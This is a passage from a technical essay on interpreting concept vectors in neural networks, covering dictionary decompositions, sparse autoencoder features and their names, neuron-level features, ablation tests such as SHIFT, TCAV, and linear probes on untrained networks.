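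| Feature | Classifier's weight | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| positive words | 1 | 1 |
| text length | −1 | 0 |
| hotels | 0 | 0.6 |

Here the pattern correctly leaves out length but wrongly includes hotels as part of what makes a review favourable. Steering with it would make a model write more favourably but also more about hotels. The classifier's weights wrongly include length instead of hotels.

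Comparing the two columns identifies both problems here, but it wouldn't always. If "positive words" were a less reliable guide, the subject would help the classifier, and "hotels" would appear in both columns. It is better to change the examples so that favourable and unfavourable reviews cover the same subjects. Fel and colleagues did the equivalent for their background direction by showing each of 64 birds on both land and water.

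Large but nearly irrelevant features can also dominate a pattern, because covariance depends on a feature's scale. Suppose the concept has a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.05 with the concept then has a covariance of 5 with it, while a feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 has a covariance of only 0.9. Haufe and colleagues suggest using correlations when this is a danger, but noise in a feature lowers its correlation with the concept. In the simulations, correlations missed much of the signal in the corner where the signal overlapped with the interference.

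Some correlations come from the concepts themselves. A patch of an image that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so across all patches, the tree feature is weaker where the car feature is stronger. The pattern for "car" then includes a negative amount of "tree". *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) avoids this by computing the covariance only over patches that contain a car, where a stronger car feature no longer implies a weaker tree feature. On artificial data with three mutually exclusive concepts, this recovered the true directions perfectly, whereas using all the patches did not.

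Their method learns a filter and a pattern for each concept together, without labels. It pushes each filter towards right angles with the other concepts' patterns, to minimise how much of those concepts it picks up. Without this step, the error in the filters' estimates of concept strength on the artificial data rose from 0.06 to 0.31. The two vectors can also be used to divide a classifier's score among concepts. A concept's contribution at one position in an image is the class vector's response to the pattern, multiplied by the amount of the concept that the filter detects there.

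In real networks, the true directions are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked whether each pattern matched its filter. They gradually altered images to increase a filter's reading and recorded the direction in which the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that direction. Patterns computed from all patches, including those without the concept, matched clearly less well.

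## How the choice of dictionary and of feature names changes the reading

Suppressors and accidental correlations can mislead a reader even when researchers agree on the features and their names, which they often don't. Two researchers can decompose the same concept vector without error into different lists of features, because their dictionaries differ or because the same dictionary allows several equally good sums.

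### Several exact answers

In the example with dogs and wolves, dog was (1, 0), wolf was (0.8, 0.6), and the only exact sum for "wild", (0.2, 0.6), was wolf minus 0.6 of dog. Suppose the dictionary gains a third feature, "forest", at (0, 1). With three features in two dimensions, "wild" now has many exact sums, including these:

| Sum | Coefficient on dog | Total of the absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
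| wolf − 0.6·dog | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.2·dog + 0.6·forest | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.25·wolf + 0.45·forest | 0 | 0.7 |

Depending on the row, a reader would conclude that wildness excludes dogs, includes a small dog component, or has nothing to do with dogs. The residual is zero in every row, so goodness of fit can't be used to choose among these readings.

The ambiguity arises because wolf is itself a sum of the other two features, 0.8·dog + 0.6·forest. Anyone can therefore add some wolf and subtract the same amount of its substitute. For any number t,

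v = (0.2 − 0.8t)·dog + t·wolf + (0.6 − 0.6t)·forest

and the rows of the table correspond to t = 1, t = 0 and t = 0.25. A ban on negative coefficients still leaves every t from 0 to 0.25. Asking for the fewest features doesn't help either, since each row uses two. The lasso's penalty favours the last row because 0.7 is the smallest possible total, while the rule of choosing the smallest sum of squares gives t = 0.26 and uses all three features. These are conventions for picking one answer, and nothing about the network makes a small total more likely to be right.

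The ambiguity is about what a vector is made of, which is usually what people want to know about a steering vector. It doesn't affect a probe's response to each feature, because that response doesn't depend on the other features in the dictionary.

### When a sparse sum is unique

Suppose two different sums, each with at most k features, both equal v. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero. If the dictionary contains no such combination, v can have only one sum of k or fewer features. In the example, no combination of two features adds up to zero, but a combination of all three does. The rule therefore guarantees uniqueness only for sums of a single feature, which excludes "wild" because it needs two.

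Nobody can check every group of 2k features in a large dictionary. A cruder test uses the dictionary's *coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two features. If v has an exact sum with fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

features, no other sum is as short, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and a search for the smallest total of absolute coefficients will find it. In plain words, a sum is certain to be unique if it is short and the features are all nearly at right angles.

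Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that dictionaries with more features than dimensions can't comfortably meet this condition, because some of their features must overlap. The sparse autoencoder that Mayne and colleagues used to examine the corrigibility vector has 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions. Even if its directions were spread as evenly as possible, μ would be at least 0.019, and the test would cover sums of at most 26 features, whereas about 173 latents are active on a typical token.

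Feature directions in real dictionaries are much less evenly spread. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Most of those that fire on over 30% have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine below −0.9. Such a pair raises μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two features, above 0.9, and the test then covers only vectors built from a single feature.

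Failing the test doesn't prove that a sum is ambiguous, because the test is for the worst possible combination of features, and typical combinations are easier to recover. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' calculation, a solver could recover far more active concepts than coherence would guarantee. But this applies to activations with few active features. A concept vector averages over many examples, so it may contain small amounts of hundreds of features.

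Costa and Tolooshams add that overlap between two features matters only if both fire on the same input. They measure interference as the features' dot product times the average product of their strengths, so two features with a cosine of 0.8 that never fire together have zero interference. For the simplest type of sparse autoencoder, they show that training pushes features that fire together towards right angles but lets other pairs overlap.

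This helps when decomposing an activation but may not help with a steering vector, which mixes features from both sets of examples, including pairs that never fire together and may overlap heavily. Restricting the solver to latents that fire on one or more of the examples would at least eliminate some false candidates, such as latent 3517, which could enter the corrigibility vector's description only because it points away from a latent that was really involved.

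### Blue squares and Einstein

Even when a dictionary allows only one way to write a concept vector as a weighted sum of its features, another dictionary can give a different sum. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough sparse autoencoder would find the "true" features of a network, a complete list of units that cannot be divided further.

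"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving latents between sparse autoencoders of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. When latents from a dictionary of 1,536 were added to one of 768, those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Latents closer to existing ones tended to increase the error, because the same information was then counted twice. A concept that ends up in the residual with a small dictionary may therefore have its own feature in a larger one.

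Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones already had, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe a case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only became more specific, but they found that some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that training had also merged features.

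In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination and describe the same object with one. Training adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, so the penalty is 2λ with the small dictionary and λ with the large one. Training therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though its features contain no new information and colour and shape are independent.

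The merged features make general concepts harder to read. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common, each merged feature is simply its colour's direction plus its shape's, and a researcher computes the mean difference between blue objects and all others. With the six-latent dictionary, the result is

blue − ½·red − ½·green

With the nine-latent dictionary, the same vector has a coefficient of ⅓ on each of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and −⅙ on each of the other six combinations. No feature in this list is called "blue", so the reader has to notice what the three positive terms have in common. This is easy with nine coloured shapes and much harder with thousands of latents that a language model has named one at a time.

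Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder to decompose the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These three describe Einstein correctly but would also fit Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes the two men must be in the remaining features or the residual. The second-level features also resembled latents from smaller dictionaries, as one would expect if large dictionaries build their latents by combining simpler ones.

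"Scientist" might split into further features, and a later layer of the network might respond to Einstein as a whole, in which case the merged latent would be the more useful unit. We can't tell from a decoder direction whether either is true, so we can't conclude that "scientist" is a basic feature and "Einstein" is not. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist, and they recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Anyone who describes a concept vector as made of certain features should also give the size of the dictionary.

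### Dictionaries that disagree

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design of sparse autoencoder suits concepts arranged in a particular way. In the most common design, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. Another design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every input. It can find some concepts that no flat boundary isolates, but it works poorly when concepts need different numbers of dimensions. For example, truth may need only one dimension, while the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, need two.

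Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder without either restriction, and it identified concepts that the standard ones had missed, in both artificial data and real activations. A concept may therefore be absent from a decomposition because of the autoencoder's design.

Training starts from random numbers, and Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that different starting numbers can produce different dictionaries, even with the same design and data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and explains part of the reason with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty. If one dictionary has two features at right angles and a second has the same features rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, both reconstruct every activation in that plane perfectly. But an activation made of one unit of a single feature in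 the first dictionary is a combination of both features in the second, each with a weight of about 0.71, ignoring signs.

A classifier that uses both strengths works equally well with either dictionary, because it can adjust its weights to the rotation. A classifier restricted to one feature may do much worse. In a real sparse autoencoder, the sparsity penalty removes some, but evidently not all, of the freedom to rotate the dictionary, since the penalty is smaller for one feature at strength 1 than for two at strength 0.71 each.

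Gupte and colleagues saw a similar effect when a network changed. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on its own output for five generations and adapted an existing sparse autoencoder to each new version. The adapted autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as for a copy of the model trained on real text. Classifiers using all the autoencoder's latents recovered their performance, but those using only the top few did not, so the information was still present but spread over more latents. Results for Gemma-2-2B varied from layer to layer.

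It is best to decompose a concept vector with several dictionaries, trained from different starting points, before drawing conclusions from individual coefficients. The comparison should cover the features' directions as well as their names, because similar directions can have different names and quite different ones can share a name.

### How features get their names

When a language model labels a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, the label is a guess about what those few passages have in common. The feature may respond to something else when it activates more weakly, and the top passages may share several properties, of which the language model picks one. That may be why the feature for places in Italy had a label about researchers.

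Researchers score a feature's description by testing whether a judge model can use it to predict the feature's behaviour. In *detection*, the judge reads the description and a new passage and predicts whether the feature will fire. In *simulation*, it predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token. Tigges and colleagues used both tests on neurons in a Qwen model, with descriptions written by AI agents that could run experiments on each neuron. In the detection test, the judge was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages on which a neuron fired from random text.

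A near-perfect score can be misleading when a description is tested only against random text, which is an easy comparison. A neuron that responds only to noble gases would pass with the description "chemistry", because random passages are rarely about chemistry. Rare features also produce many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

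To test simulation, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with those the judge had predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that the test could reverse. This test is more demanding because it depends on the strength of each activation and on whether errors affect the model's predictions. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

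Researchers don't agree on how often feature names are wrong, partly because a name can be right about what activates a feature and wrong about how the feature affects the model's output, or the reverse. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to produce "John", both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's label, an automated description of the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. This label would mislead someone reading a steering vector, who would care more about the neuron's effect than about the text that activates it.

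Other features have no single correct name. Sun and colleagues found that some latents that fire very often seem to represent whatever the current text is about. In one passage, a pair of opposite latents in Gemma 2 2B distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. They steered the model with these latents and used a judge model to classify which of the two topics the output resembled. The judge model labeled 4.3% of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same passage, and 71.1% when the examples came from other passages.

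The latents may instead stand for some abstract property that nobody has recognised. In either case, "healthcare" would be a misleading name for a coefficient in a concept vector. Other frequent latents track the position in a sentence or favour words with a certain first letter. Frequent latents aren't simply faults of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, hardly any frequent latents appeared.

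### Latents with no obvious words

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a latent's meaning in the model's weights instead of in example texts. To find the words a latent promotes, they take the dot product of its decoder direction with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. To find the words that activate it, they use its encoder direction and the tokens' input vectors instead.

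Here, a latent counts as "semantic" if it passes three tests: its ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled alike, those tokens have similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. One latent in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Averaged over the layers, 24.0% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests for the words they promote.

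The other three quarters may still be meaningful. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half the latents in that layer fail each test by design, and at most half can pass all three. The tests also favour features about particular words. A latent for sarcasm or legal reasoning could have a clear meaning without promoting ten similarly spelled tokens.

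The share's variation with depth is more informative because it barely depended on the cut-offs. In the Gemma models, semantic latents were most common in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early latents responded to a coherent group of words but almost none promoted one, and the reverse was true in the late layers. Labels based on what activates a latent may therefore suit Llama's early layers, and labels based on its output may suit the late ones.

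Liu and Deng argue that some latents matter for what they do inside the network, such as changing which earlier words the next layer pays attention to, even when they don't correspond to any word themselves. This kind of involvement peaked in the middle layers. A description of such a latent's top passages would be accurate but would miss this role. If the latent has a large coefficient in a concept vector, that suggests part of the vector affects attention in a way the label doesn't capture.

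### The renewed case for neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. When its researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

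Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field misread this evidence. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B count the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate *poles*. They suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Newer models and better tools explain part of the change from the 2023 figures, but the criteria also differ. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees these responses as extensions of one job, while someone who saw only the final list of passages might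 call them unrelated.

Image models provide a cleaner test of whether neurons mix concepts because the network lacks space. In InceptionV1, the network that convinced many researchers that neurons mix concepts, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If lack of space had caused the mixing, smaller versions of the changed network should have had more of it. Instead, they had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

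Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output on a given input, rather than what makes it fire, and found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

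Other work from 2026 supports parts of the case for using neurons as features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder latents. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, and that they have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and that the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

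Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's result, because a neuron can add one concept in one sentence and a different one in the next. Because concept vectors average over many sentences, a large coefficient on such a neuron doesn't show which of its roles the concept involves.

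The 90% figure also still needs an independent test, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to provide one. It has also raised a doubt about *mixture-of-experts* models, in which neurons look especially selective. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

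### What a dictionary of neurons would settle

Neurons are part of the network, so everyone who uses them as the dictionary gets the same one, without choosing initial values or a dictionary size. If a concept vector consists of weights on the neurons of one layer, as in Net2Vec, its coefficients are unique because each neuron has its own coordinate.

Most concept vectors for language models are directions in the residual stream, where the neurons' output vectors overlap. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts that networks at full capacity will compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a residual stream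 with a few thousand dimensions. A solver that uses their output vectors as a dictionary has the same problem as in the dog, wolf and forest example, but on a much larger scale.

For a mean difference, though, there is a way around the solver. Each neuron j adds its activation times a fixed vector oⱼ to the residual stream, so averaging over the two sets of examples and subtracting gives

v = δ₁o₁ + δ₂o₂ + … + g

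where δⱼ is the difference in neuron j's average activation between the two sets, and g is the part that comes from the attention layers and the initial token vectors. Researchers can measure every δⱼ directly, so they don't have to choose among equally good sums. These coefficients record how the network produced the difference. They are not necessarily a good summary of what it contains, since two neurons that write in opposite directions can both have large coefficients and cancel each other out. A probe has no such record, because the network didn't build it.

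The sum is also very long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep its prediction error within 2.9% of normal. A reader would have to group neurons with similar roles or keep only the largest terms, and either choice brings back some of the arbitrariness that using neurons was meant to remove.

Names can also mislead, and the sign of a neuron's coefficient needs particular care. A negative coefficient on a sparse autoencoder's latent usually means less of the named feature, but a neuron can be active in both directions and have a different effect in each. The "John" neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, which adds its output vector with a minus sign. A steering vector with a coefficient of −1 on that neuron would therefore push the model towards "John", though a reader who knew only the neuron's name would expect the opposite.

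## Testing whether the network uses the features that a reading names

A sum can fit well and use accurate names without describing how the network works. Suppose the vector for "zebra" has a positive coefficient on "grass". People draw three different conclusions from such a number, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The vector contains grass | A sum that fits well and gives grass a similar coefficient with other dictionaries |
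| Grass helps to predict zebras | A classifier that does worse on new photographs without the grass feature |
| The network uses grass to recognise zebras | A change in the network's answer when researchers change the grass feature inside it |

In safari photographs, grass helps to predict zebras even if the network ignores it. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

### Removing a feature

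With a sparse autoencoder, researchers run an input up to the layer of interest and write the activation as

a = z₁f₁ + … + zₙfₙ + q + ε

where ε is the autoencoder's error. They set zᵢ to zero, leave everything else alone and run the rest of the network on the result. If m is the output of interest, such as the score for "zebra", the effect of removing feature i is

m(a − zᵢfᵢ) − m(a)

Keeping the error term ε ensures that the change comes from the feature and not from the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. The SpLiCE edit that removed "glasses" lacked this safeguard.

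Running the network again for each of thousands of features is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect of removing a feature from the slope of m at a, as −zᵢ(∇m·fᵢ). This estimate is exact for a linear probe, but it can be far off when m levels off. For example, if m is the smaller of zᵢ and 1, and zᵢ is 3, removing the feature lowers m by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead average the slope at ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength. In this example, their method estimates a drop of 1.2, which is much closer to the true drop of 1.

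Almost any large enough change to an activation will damage the output, so the test needs a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports such a control for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average.

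Suppressing a single feature can have only a small effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing one feature across the whole image lowered the right class's score by only 0.098 on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. The network may still rely on a feature when suppressing it has a small effect. If either of two near-duplicate features is enough for the right answer, removing one changes nothing, and only removing both reveals that the network relies on them.

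The effect of removing a latent should also be specific to the intended output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this in a small artificial network by dividing the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the removal did only general damage. The measure can expose a latent whose decoder direction matches the feature but whose encoder doesn't fire when the feature is present, because removing that latent has no effect.

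Even a successful and specific edit is weak evidence for the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training. On a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one attribute without changing the others, the random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Directions that could move only a little from their random start scored up to 0.78, matching or beating fully trained ones. Random features from the same dictionary therefore control only for the choice of features, so testing the dictionary itself requires a random dictionary.

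Another check is to repeat the removal with a second autoencoder trained from a different starting point. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) did this for two image encoders, pairing features that pointed in similar directions. Removing one feature had nearly the same effect on the encoder's output as removing its partner in 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the layer and the dictionary size. The share was 0% for random directions. Trained features evidently capture something about the network that random directions don't, but features that point in similar directions can still have different effects when removed.

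### SHIFT and the nurses

The best-known test of whether feature names are good enough to act on is SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), from the same paper by Marks and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell biographies of nurses from biographies of professors. All the nurses in the training data were women and all the professors were men, so the classifier could label every training biography correctly by detecting gender.

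They then estimated which features most affected the classifier's accuracy and found 67 across several parts of the network. For each one, they looked at the passages that activated it and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set them to zero. They made these choices without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

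The test set had equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
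| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This design tests whether the classifier detects nurses or women. The two readings predict the same answers on the training data but opposite answers for male nurses and female professors. The original classifier mostly answered as if it detected women, and removing the features that people had interpreted as gender changed this behavior. Removing 55 random features instead changed no result by more than 0.1 points.

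The retrained classifier is even stronger evidence. Marks and colleagues retrained it on the same biased biographies, in which gender predicted every answer. If much usable information about gender had remained in the activations, the classifier would have learned to rely on it again.

Removing the features worked less well in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The classifier's answers stopped following gender, but its accuracy on professions rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. After retraining, it reached 95.0%. Some of the removed features presumably also carried information about professions, so calling them "irrelevant" was not quite right.

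### Deleting the word "she"

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too easy. Ten of the 55 features come from the start of the network, where an activation carries little information beyond the current word. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, close to the results for removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

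This task can be done without features. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a probe on an early layer gave 93.7% and 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Any dictionary with entries for words like "she" and "his" could have passed this test, even if its more abstract features had inaccurate names.

SHIFT still has one advantage over deleting gendered words, which is that someone reading the 67 features could discover that gender is the problem without already suspecting it. But the experiment gives little reason to expect SHIFT to succeed with a concept that isn't tied to particular words, such as whether a model tells people what they want to hear. The more abstract features did contribute something, though, since worst-group accuracy without the word-level features was 58.5%, well above the original 24.4%.

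In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller tried to remove stereotypes about race, gender and professions from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. Removing features chosen for their estimated effect on the output reduced the stereotypes and preserved the model's ability to recognise groups from names. This is harder than deleting gender altogether, because the edit has to remove one use of the information and keep another.

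### From a reader to a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for sparse autoencoders, with a language model in place of the human judge. They rank each latent by

(w·fᵢ) × (its average strength with the concept − its average strength without it)

where w is the probe's weight vector. This multiplies the probe's response to the feature by the feature's coefficient in the mean difference. In the example of favourable reviews, the product is zero both for "text length", whose average doesn't differ, and for "hotels", which has no weight, so only "positive words" remains.

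The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training data − original accuracy)

For the Pythia classifier without retraining, this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The method also worked on Amazon reviews, and newer autoencoder designs clearly beat the standard one.

Karvonen and colleagues extend the idea to data without a built-in bias. They train a probe for each of several related classes, remove the latents most important to one probe and check that the other probes keep their accuracy.

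These scores are weaker evidence about names than the original experiment's results. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the language-model judge had a correlation of 0.81, so an autoencoder can do well whether or not anyone reads its latents. The standard version in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests, skips the judge and picks latents with a probe trained on gender labels. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses that version to compare ways of training autoencoders. A high score shows that a dictionary keeps gender and profession in separate latents, which a good reading requires, but it doesn't show that anyone has read those latents correctly.

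### What the residual does alone

Steering with a vector rebuilt from its named features tests only the part that the reading explains, so the residual r needs its own test. For a probe, researchers can measure how well the named sum and r each classify new examples. For a steering vector, they can steer with the named sum, with r, and with a random vector as long as r. If r alone produces the behaviour and the random vector doesn't, the list of features omits something that matters. The named sum and r may both work, since networks often store the same information more than once.

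The part of an activation that the features leave unexplained can matter even when it is small. The errors of Marks and colleagues' autoencoders made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Yet when they studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are", removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. When they instead kept every error and removed a few of the most important features, the model could no longer do the task. The model therefore needed the unexplained part as well as the named features.

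### What TCAV measures

A coefficient describes how a concept vector is built. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ask instead what happens to the network's output when an activation moves slightly in the direction of a concept. For class k and a concept vector v of length 1, the answer is the *directional derivative*

S(a) = ∇hₖ(a)·v

where hₖ is the score for the class as a function of the activation. If S(a) is positive, a little more of "striped" raises the score for "zebra" on that photograph. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), reports the fraction of photographs of the class for which S(a) is positive.

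At the last layer, hₖ is linear, so S(a) is the same dot product wₖ·v for every photograph and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers, the derivative depends on the input. If the zebra score is the strength of "stripes" multiplied by the strength of "horse", for example, the derivative along stripes equals the strength of "horse". More stripes then raise the score in a picture of a horse but not in a picture of a deckchair, and no fixed coefficient on stripes can describe both cases.

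Even a meaningless set of images yields a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues typically train 500 versions of the vector, each with different random counterexamples. They accept the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5.

They also tested the method on networks when they roughly knew what each one relied on. They added captions such as "cab" to photographs and varied how often the captions were wrong, which produced some networks that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object. They checked what each network relied on by testing it on one kind of evidence at a time. As Yeh and colleagues recount, 50 people then had to say what a network relied on. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, about the rate for guessing, while people given TCAV scores were almost always right.

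TCAV also has limits. Its score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a concept that barely matters in every photograph can score 1, the same as a decisive concept. The derivative measures the effect of a tiny step, which may not predict the effect of removing the concept entirely. Finally, v is normally a filter, which can give the wrong sign, as it did for some of Pahde and colleagues' artificial birds.

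### Accurate probes on random networks

A probe's accuracy is often the first evidence that a network represents a concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. A layer with random weights turns its input into many different curved functions. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth quantity, so a linear probe can read that quantity accurately.

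They built a simulation in which two hidden numbers determined every input. A linear probe could read both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 neurons wide. They then trained networks with 1,024 neurons to output the numbers, with and without a penalty on large weights. *Forward* accuracy is the share of the variation in the hidden numbers that a linear probe can predict from the activations, and *reverse* accuracy is the share of the variation in the activations that can be predicted from the hidden numbers.

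| Network | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without the penalty | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Trained with the penalty | 1.000 | 0.9935 |

The two can differ. For example, if an activation consists of ten unrelated numbers that vary equally, and one of them is the concept, a probe can read the concept perfectly even though it accounts for only a tenth of the variation. Reading a number from a direction with little variation takes large weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore increases the number's share of the variation, which raises the reverse accuracy.

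Reverse accuracy is one of three diagnostics that Kutluozen and colleagues propose. Another, *spectral concentration*, measures how well the concepts predict the directions in which activations vary most, after rescaling so that activations vary equally along each direction. The third tests whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another, such as a different drawing style.

They applied all three to image networks, using artificial scenes in which they controlled the positions of people and animals. For one version of DINOv3, a network that Meta trained without labels, probes predicted 88% of the variation in the positions. For an untrained copy, they predicted 33%, or 66% when better tuned. The reverse accuracy, for predicting activations from positions, was only 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. In one drawing style, the positions could have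 accounted for at most 61% of the variation in the activations. The trained network reached about a third of that limit and the untrained one about a twentieth.

The positions were concentrated in the leading directions of the trained network, and the probes still worked in a new style, though less accurately. Their predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.91 in the original style and 0.65 in the new one, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for the untrained copy. On photographs of celebrities, trained networks reached 28% to 36% of the limit, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained ones.

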